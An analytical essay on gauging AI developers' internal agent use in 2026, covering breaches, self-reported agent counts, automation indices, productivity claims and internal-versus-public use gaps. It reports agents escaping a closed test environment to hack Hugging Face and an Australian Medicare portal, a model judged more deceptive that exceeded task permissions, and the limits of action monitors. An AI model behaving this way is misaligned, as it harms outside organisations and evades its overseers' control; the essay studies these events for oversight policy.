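OpenAI had signs of a problem before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the open internet from a supposedly closed environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

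Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI did not know either. It asked Hugging Face that day whether OpenAI had been affected, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the attack a day later.

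The first public trace was an attack by unidentified agents, which criminals with a capable model could also have carried out. It became evidence about a developer's internal agents only when OpenAI came forward, eight weeks after agents in its training runs first gained unauthorised internet access.

In the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, nobody outside OpenAI noticed anything. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It entered Medicare's statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

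OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released in the Australian parliament. Four weeks later it emailed the responsible agency's address for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours after it arrived. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

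Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That attack was discovered because the victim had good monitoring, and its discovery led to the review that found this breach.

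The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people look. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A developer that spent nothing on such a search would have fewer known incidents. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The timing may be a coincidence, or the first case may have prompted them to check their logs or made it easier to disclose incidents.

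OpenAI's review covers billions of agent runs, so incidents on this scale could occur even if the chance of trouble in any single run is tiny. A developer with very few customers can still run agents billions of times, and that many runs greatly raises the chance of an incident. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from the incidents alone, because they don't know how many runs there were or how many incidents remain undiscovered.

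Both cases are strong evidence for premise 1, that agents can do harm from inside a developer. They are weaker evidence about internal use, because the agents were being tested, not doing research or engineering for OpenAI's staff. A developer might test agents on a huge scale while automating little of its research, or automate much of its research without any break-ins. An incident can also be too small to affect general statistics. Polls by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in June and September, summarised in *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but a question put to individuals is unlikely to pick up intrusions at a hundred or so organisations.

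In September OpenAI began to report unexpected behaviour by its agents more openly. It revealed six other cases in the week before ITPro's article on the Medicare breach. At the October hearing Kwon promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, even when its information was incomplete. He said that OpenAI was now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. If the company keeps these promises, the victim of a breach like the Medicare one should hear about it within days instead of months. The count of incidents will probably also rise, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether agents are behaving worse or OpenAI is reporting more.

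### What moved in 2026, and when

Figures that OpenAI published in September show fairly clearly when its internal use of agents grew. The agents' running time passed the staff's working time at some point after the start of June. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents was roughly $150 from June into July, then rose steeply to about $600 by late August.

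Revenue rose well before that. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when, according to Epoch AI, demand for the leading models was exploding, particularly for coding and agents. This gives the critic of premise 3 some support. Anyone who followed the sales figures could have guessed by April that agents had become useful to engineers, including those at the developers. The guess would have been right, but revenue doesn't show how much the developers used agents or when they started. Anthropic's sales would look the same whether its own staff ran 300 agents or 30,000. Those sales also come from released models, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that nobody could buy.

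No plausible change in developers' internal use of agents would have affected the number of weekly users or the Census Bureau's figure. Estimates of computing power come out months after the period they cover. Epoch AI published its estimate for the end of 2025 in May 2026, and on the same schedule an estimate for the end of 2026 would appear around May 2027. That estimate would still not separate agents from other uses of the chips.

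The Hugging Face attack was the earliest outside sign of agents specifically inside a developer, but outsiders could link it to them only from 21 July, when OpenAI came forward. A trigger based on that disclosure would have fired more than a month after an agent entered the Medicare portal. On 21 July, OpenAI had not yet found the Medicare breach in its own records, and the Australian government would not learn of it for another seven weeks.

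## What developers report about their own agents

Developers can count their agents more easily than outsiders can, because the agents run on the developers' own computers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a count, eleven days apart, along with figures on what the agents do and how much supervision they need. These voluntary reports are the most direct evidence for premise 2, that internal use can grow large before comparable public use exists, but each company chose its own units, so the figures take some work to interpret.

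### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. One agent running for 24 hours makes three agent-workdays, so OpenAI's average is equivalent to roughly one agent per researcher running day and night. The average doesn't measure how much that agent gets done.

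It is also unclear which agents OpenAI counted. According to eWeek, the total includes sub-agents, the helpers that an agent launches to handle parts of its task. OpenAI states this only for a separate measure, the number of agents people run at the same time. If the total includes sub-agents, a researcher who starts one agent that splits its work among ten helpers adds the hours of eleven agents to the total.

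Individual use probably varies widely around the average. Daily computing use at the 90th percentile is about twelve times that of the median researcher. A small group of heavy users may account for most of the agents' running time. OpenAI applies the term "researcher" to everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Other evidence also suggests that researchers are getting more technical help from agents. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours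 for people with broken experiments. OpenAI does not think the questions have moved to another channel staffed by people.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The success rates leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and if most of those sessions failed, the published rates are too high.

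Based on these measurements, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent intervention is consistent with that definition, but it means that the 3.1 agent-workdays include work that a person had to rescue.

### Anthropic's automation index

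Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, reports about 30,000 agents at any one time. The count covers the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic also introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which estimates the share of the work of building AI that AI systems do.

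The index uses a scale that Epoch AI had proposed three months earlier. Economists who study automation often rely on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help much here. One task, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks specific to AI developers, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI used the same categories to sort its agents' work.

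Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 according to how much of it current AI systems do. The table applies the scale to an invented task, finding out why a training run crashed.

| Level | Epoch AI's term | What happens after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | An engineer does everything. |
| 1 | Marginal | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| 2 | Assists | The AI searches the logs, while the engineer runs the investigation and checks every step. |
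| 3 | Collaborates | The AI tests several possible causes on the engineer's instructions. The engineer decides what to try next and pieces the results together. |
| 4 | Leads | The engineer asks for a fix. The AI finds the fault and repairs it, and the engineer supervises and approves the repair. |
| 5 | Autonomous | The AI notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run with little or no human involvement. |

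By August, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so about two thirds was at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work". That figure is easy to misread because it includes the work that Claude leads.

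Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. Epoch AI called even its own ratings "quite subjective". The difference between levels 3 and 4 depends on who made the decisions along the way, and a Slack thread may not record that. Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another possible source of error, because if an agent wrongly reports that its repair worked, a second copy of the model reading the same thread may well accept that report.

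An index that counts work above a threshold can also rise sharply when little has changed. For example, a team's engineers might step in three times per task in February and once per task in August. If the raters treat two or more interventions as collaboration, every task would move from level 3 to level 4 and the index would go from 0 to 100%, although the engineers still step in on every task. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come only from the threshold, but it does not mean that Claude's contribution grew twenty-six-fold.

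Epoch AI notes that future systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble current research, which any list of tasks drawn from human work would miss. For example, agents might not need to write each other memos. A developer could then report slow automation of its memo-writing while its agents did important work that wasn't on the list.

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. A monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of those. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed or how serious the blocked actions were.

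### Why the two counts do not make a ranking

It is tempting to convert both companies' figures into the same unit. If 30,000 agents run continuously, they produce

30,000 × 24 / 8 = 90,000 agent-workdays a day.

OpenAI gives only a ratio, so the calculation needs a number of staff. With an assumed 1,000 researchers, the total is

3.1 × 1,000 = 3,100 agent-workdays a day.

Anthropic would seem to use agents 29 times as much as OpenAI. This is almost certainly wrong, for several reasons:

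- Agents may count as running while they wait for an experiment to finish or a person to reply. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would have run for about 22 million hours in August. If the billion decisions came from the same agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That is slow for an agent busily editing code, so many of them were probably waiting.
- The companies may treat sub-agents differently. An agent with ten helpers could be one agent or eleven.
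- Anthropic's figure covers research and engineering on a single platform, whereas OpenAI's covers its research organisation and, by its own account, most but not all of the agent use there.
- The number of researchers is invented. OpenAI's total rises or falls in direct proportion to it.

Fairly small changes to these assumptions remove the gap, so either company could be ahead. If Anthropic's agents were active for a tenth of the time, their total would fall to 9,000 agent-workdays. If OpenAI's research organisation had 3,000 people, its total would rise to 9,300.

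This uncertainty does not undermine the evidence for premise 2. OpenAI's ratio does not depend on the number of researchers, and it shows that agents now run for more hours than the staff work. Anthropic's count would still amount to thousands of agent-workdays a day even if nine in ten of its agents were idle. But neither figure can support a common threshold for triggering a rule. A rule that took effect at 10,000 agent-workdays a day would apply to Anthropic only if waiting counted as work.

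### Code that AI writes

Before developers published counts of agents, the usual sign of internal use was the share of code that AI wrote. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was first released in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

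Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's true share is well above 80%. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and wrote a fifth of it themselves, each would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. That seems unlikely at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. If engineers wrote half as much by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would be about 94%.

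At that level, the measure is almost uninformative. If engineers kept writing the same amount by hand and Claude's output grew until the total doubled again, Claude's share would rise only from 94% to 97%. A code share therefore works best as an early sign that a company has started to use agents, and it tracks growth poorly once agents write most of the code.

Companies also define the share of code written by AI differently. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. A figure like that may include short suggestions that an engineer accepts while typing, which don't involve an agent.

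In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. But some easily produced code is clearly worth having. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic gained a more reliable system without saving four years of anyone's time.

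### How much faster does the work go?

The same difficulty affects the best-known claim about internal uplift, that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a model the company was already using internally. The claim appeared in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded by distinguishing several possible meanings of "four times".

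Redwood Research prefers a measure it calls serial labour acceleration. For Anthropic, this is how much faster staff would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to get as much done without AI as they do now with it. If the figure is four times, AI is transforming the company. Another measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That figure could easily be four times or more, as with the 800 fixes, because people take on extra work when AI makes it easy. For that reason, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called this second measure, along with the share of work done by AI, relatively useless.

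Redwood Research's own rough guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55. It then estimated what such gains would do to AI progress, assuming that research speeds up by

(labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With the same computing power, a fourfold labour speedup makes research a little over twice as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which the extra labour does not affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research's own guess of a 1.55-fold labour speedup would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and Redwood Research says other plausible values would change the result substantially.

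Anthropic's system card had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. In Redwood Research's model, an uplift of a little over fivefold is enough. The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its risk assessments. If staff were four times as productive in the sense Redwood Research prefers, Anthropic was close to that threshold when it described itself as far from it.

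Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind the figure. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* supplied some details. In March, the company asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects partly addresses the problem of extra work. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than the median answer of about four times. METR (2026) considered the survey results in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

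In October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Under Redwood Research's formula, a twelvefold labour speedup would make AI progress almost three times as fast.

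Anthropic's other estimates are lower, and they come from test results instead of staff opinion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speedup in progress at 1.7 times. The earlier card for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, put it at least at 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Redwood Research was right to distrust the survey, but its forecast now looks too low.

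Measures of results always give late warning, because a speedup in capabilities becomes visible only once a model has those capabilities, as METR (2026) pointed out in July. Counts of agents and experiments give earlier warning but are harder to interpret. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, which alone would allow more experiments. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than its activity figures rise, in line with Amdahl's law.

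According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a measure closer to results in November. It showed how its models' perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same series and proposed it as a way to pace AI development. Such a series could show that progress is speeding up, but not whether agents are the reason.

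### Who picks the figures

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the target of an AI research intern by September 2026, and it published its figures in the first week of that month. Willison joked that it was "RSI day" (recursive self-improvement) at the company, because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also published an essay that discussed the subject. OpenAI later repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay that explains why customers will find more work worth paying for as models improve. Anthropic released its index five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and by November it was preparing to list its shares. A high figure could impress investors and customers, and it could also make the case for regulation more urgent.

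METR warned in a July note that reports of AI contributions to AI research are biased towards successes. The anecdotes in both companies' posts probably have this bias, but some of the figures are less flattering. OpenAI disclosed how often people step in, and Anthropic disclosed how few flagged transcripts its staff read, though neither had to.

OpenAI's post also reports that on 7 August the company tightened security around Astra, its most capable model, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting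 the riskiest model therefore barely reduced the company's training activity. Most of the displaced training moved to models with fewer controls, so a regulator who could see only total computing power would have noticed almost no change.

When the two companies published these figures, outside checks were still mostly at the planning stage. Anthropic planned to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they could monitor metrics such as the automation index. OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the related question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.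 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic also plans to publish its metrics regularly. A series with fixed definitions would be more useful than another striking number, and would make it harder for the company to quietly drop a measure if the results became unfavorable.

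## How far internal use runs ahead of public use

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September show that agents do a great deal of work inside both companies. Under Premise 2, this work also grows large before comparable public use exists. Staff can be ahead of the public in two ways. In a release gap, they have a model that outsiders cannot yet use or test. In an intensity gap, they have the same tool as everyone else but use it much more heavily. Outsiders can then test the tool freely, but they can't see how much work the developer gives it.

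### Models that staff get first

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be public for months. Delaney and Acharya use this example in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) to argue that developers increasingly keep their most capable systems to themselves. They write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all spend months inside the company before release, partly for safety testing, which they welcome. Like Stix and colleagues, they expected developers to keep their best research tools from rivals, which would widen the gap between internal and public systems. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on company data, that only its own engineers could use.

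The mathematics model is better evidence of access than of use, because a developer could run such a model on one set of competition problems and do little else with it.

Developers announce when they release a model but seldom say when their staff started using it. As a result, many of the dates needed to measure the gap are missing.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the developer | Access for outsiders | Gap |
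|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Unknown | Early August 2025 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By August 2025 | Still months away in August 2025 | Months, exact length unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Selected customers by 7 April 2026 | About 6 weeks to selected customers |
| OpenAI's long-running model | By May 2026 | None by 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | Selected organisations from 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
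| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | No end date |

Mythos Preview is the only one of the six with a firm date for first internal use. According to its system card, staff got access to an early version on 24 February, after an alignment review. By 7 April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out, staff were using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work, some of it without frequent human involvement. A small group of customers had access by then, but the general public did not. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi explains that open access would have given attackers a huge supply of previously unknown security flaws.

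In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to trusted partners. If Fable 5 counts as the public's equivalent of Mythos Preview, the public waited about three and a half months for it and still has no equivalent for the blocked tasks.

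OpenAI built the long-running model to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company announced in about May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model until OpenAI paused access because of unwanted behaviour, and they regained access a few weeks before the July post. Counting from the start date alone would therefore overstate how long staff had the model.

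The August date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's account of tightening security around the model, and it shows only that the model existed by then. OpenAI's system card describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, so staff may have started using the model later. They may also have started much earlier, before OpenAI tightened its rules. The release was gradual, beginning with a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

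GPT-6.1 Astra may never reach the public. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes the decision not to release it to safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model, and if the bar for internal use is lower, a model that is unfit for release could still be approved for staff.

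For models that are released, the known gaps run from about six weeks to several months, and GPT-4's six months in 2022 and 2023 fits that range. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since developers and journalists pay most attention to unusual models. Some models have no gap to measure, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

### The same tool, used far more heavily

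The best evidence on how intensively people use agents comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). It compares the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, first released in April 2025, among three groups up to 11 June 2026: people with personal accounts, people with accounts from their employer, and OpenAI's own workers. Software classified the requests, so the researchers did not read users' messages. Four of the six researchers worked at OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

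Much of the comparison uses output tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces. Johnston and colleagues added up the tokens each group generated with Codex and with ChatGPT, then calculated Codex's share.

| Measure, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Employer accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past four weeks | Under 1% | 17.3% | Over 95% |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
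| Codex users who ran several agents at once during the week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow, or "skill", during the week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The 99.8% figure partly reflects that agents write far more text than chatbots do. If one coding task produces 50,000 tokens and a chatbot's answer produces 500, someone who gives Codex a single task and asks ChatGPT a hundred questions would generate half of their tokens with Codex. Heavy users also dominate the total. For the average OpenAI worker, Codex's share was lower, at more than 85%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

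The effect is larger outside OpenAI. The average engineer with an employer account produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all tokens these engineers produced. Most of them used it little or not at all, while a minority used it heavily. A regulator who saw only the 88.3% might think that outside engineers had nearly caught up with OpenAI's.

The median user in OpenAI's research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both products. The increase was 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The research department's growth over those roughly seven months is equivalent to doubling about every 38 days. At that rate, use would grow about 27-fold during a six-month delay in a trigger. But token counts only measure the amount of text, and an agent stuck repeating itself also produces a lot of text.

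The figures for running time are less dramatic. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents working in parallel around the clock. These figures cover the whole company and exclude agents that staff launch automatically in batches. That may partly explain why 2.5 hours is so much lower than the 24.8 hours per researcher that OpenAI reported for August, which was also an average rather than a median.

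The comparison probably exaggerates the gap for two reasons. It covers only OpenAI's products, so an outside engineer who asks ChatGPT questions and writes code with Anthropic's Claude Code would appear not to use coding agents. OpenAI's workers have much less reason to use a competitor's agent. The two products also overlap, because both can use tools. In the week before 11 June, 21.9% of ChatGPT's turns involved a tool, compared with 60.3% of Codex's.

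### Insiders started late

Early access was not enough to make OpenAI's workers heavy users of Codex before or soon after its release. Through August 2025, four months after the public release, the average OpenAI worker used Codex for less than 10% of their tokens. The average engineer reached half by December, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments followed only around April 2026, a year after the release.

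Public access to Codex therefore came months before OpenAI's own engineers relied on it heavily, the reverse of the order in a release gap. In that time, outsiders could have learned a lot about what the agent could do. Testing it in April would not have told them everything, because the first version was limited and worked only from a command line, and later versions ran on better models. Testing also would not have shown them that OpenAI was about to reorganise the whole company's work around the agent.

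Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on capability, people would use the tool in similar ways wherever the same model was available. They attribute the differences partly to the workplace. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use AI, and it held training sessions to help spread Codex to every department. At an OpenAI event in July, two of the researchers also mentioned managers who encouraged use and enthusiasts on each team who showed colleagues what to do (OpenAI, 2026).

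Developers can use agents more heavily than their customers do even when both have the same models. Entire departments at OpenAI switched mostly to agents within two or three weeks, and a customer that made the same effort might switch about as quickly. This gap in use could last for years at a cautious bank but disappear in a month at a start-up.

Codex use among non-developers later grew faster outside OpenAI than inside it, mostly because OpenAI started from a higher level. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among people with personal accounts and 189-fold among those with employer accounts, but only 12-fold inside OpenAI. If about 95% of OpenAI's non-developers used Codex after that 12-fold increase, about 8% did at the start, ignoring any growth in the workforce. Even universal adoption would have been only a 12.5-fold increase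 from there. A 189-fold increase is possible only where almost nobody used the tool at the start.

The public was catching up in the number of users, but OpenAI's heaviest users were pulling further ahead in running time. Daily running time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88% inside the company from early April to June. Over the sample period, the same measure rose by roughly 25% for employer accounts and 50% for personal accounts. Running time matters more than the number of users for the risks in premise 1.

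However, public use was almost certainly always larger in total hours. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by the start of June, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). If each averaged one minute of agent time a day, their use would total about 83,000 hours a day. A hypothetical staff of 5,000 at the median of 2.5 hours would total 12,500, and even five times that would be less than the public's total.

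At least for Codex, Premise 2 therefore holds only if "comparable" refers to how much each person or company uses agents, not to total use. That reading is reasonable, since 5 million people with an agent each cannot edit a developer's training code, while a few thousand employees might be able to.

The weekly user count was still a poor guide to how much OpenAI used agents internally. Codex's five million weekly users equal a ninth of the Digital Services Act's threshold, which counts only users in the European Union, and Codex's users live all over the world. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative as agents spread. They suggest tracking how long agents run, how difficult the tasks people delegate are, and how many agents people run at once.

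### How many months?

The gap in intensity of use can be measured by how long ago insiders were at outsiders' current level. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI's usage patterns in the second half of 2025 looked much like those of outside organisations in June 2026, which puts OpenAI between five and eleven months ahead.

OpenAI's lead over outside users differs by occupation. By December, its average engineer was already producing more than half of their tokens with Codex. Outside engineers were at 26.8% the following June, so OpenAI's engineers must have passed that level at least six months earlier. Their lead was probably less than ten months, because OpenAI's workers were still using Codex very little the previous August.

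OpenAI's lead is shorter in legal work. The average legal user with an employer account was at 1.9% in June. OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments went from close to zero in January to about 20% by early April, so they passed 1.9% two to five months before June.

A reasonable range for the lead is therefore two to eleven months, with engineering in the upper half. The release gap should not be added to this, because a comparison by calendar date already includes any delay before outsiders got the newer models that run in Codex. The range comes from a single product at a single company, and it measures only how long ago OpenAI's workers were where outsiders are now. Outsiders may need much longer to reach the level OpenAI's workers had in June, or may never reach it. The lead has no upper limit for a model that stays inside the company.

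Safety concerns lengthen internal use's lead over public use when they delay public release but not staff access, as happened with Mythos Preview. Pausing internal work can shorten the lead because staff lose access too, as they did while OpenAI's long-running model was paused. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written in August while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally was also becoming riskier, and described stronger safeguards at every stage of training. When safeguards delay training, they delay internal use as well as public release.

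A chip shortage mainly delays public use, because a few thousand employees need far less computing power than millions of customers. A developer can avoid that delay by cutting back on other uses of its chips. According to an unconfirmed report summarised by gentic.news, OpenAI cancelled its video generator Sora to free chips for launching and running GPT-5.5.

If Delaney and Acharya are right about developers' incentives, commercial secrecy would lengthen the lead most for models that are good at AI research. They also think the delay could help by providing an "adaptation buffer", during which selected cybersecurity firms use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar. This would give a few outsiders early access but would hardly affect a count of users.

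Competition usually shortens the gap between internal and public use. Once a rival sells a comparable model, a developer that holds its own back loses sales and protects little. But if the companies are mainly racing to improve their next models, each has a reason to keep its best research agent for its own staff. Competition may therefore bring good products to the public sooner while doing little to speed the release of the models that matter most for premise 2.

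## Capability tests and productivity studies as a substitute

A capability evaluation needs only a model and a set of tasks, so it can be run before even the developer's staff start using the model. Suppose tests show that a model can do pieces of AI research that would take a person several hours. If its developer has plenty of chips and too few researchers, the developer will probably use that model heavily, whether or not it discloses this.

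The model doesn't have to be reliable for this to happen. Say a task would take a researcher *T* hours, an agent completes it with probability *p*, and briefing the agent and checking its work take *c* hours. Handing over the task saves time on average when

*p* × *T* > *c*

For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to brief and check, the agent needs to succeed only 17% of the time. OpenAI reported in November that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. With the costs assumed here, OpenAI's researchers would have saved time by handing over such tasks even in March. (The formula ignores the price of computing and any mistakes the checker misses.)

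Many customers need agents that succeed more than half the time. The discussion around Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the point that a 50% success rate is transformative for a researcher who keeps the good results and discards the rest, but a disaster for a company whose agents' output goes straight to customers. Most work inside an AI developer is closer to the researcher's case, which is a reason to expect heavy internal use before comparable commercial use.

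The inference is weaker about when heavy use begins. OpenAI's workers barely used Codex for four months after its release, although they had every opportunity. A test can show that heavy use has become worthwhile, but learning whether it has begun still requires information from inside the company.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test of this kind measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to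 human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is four hours.

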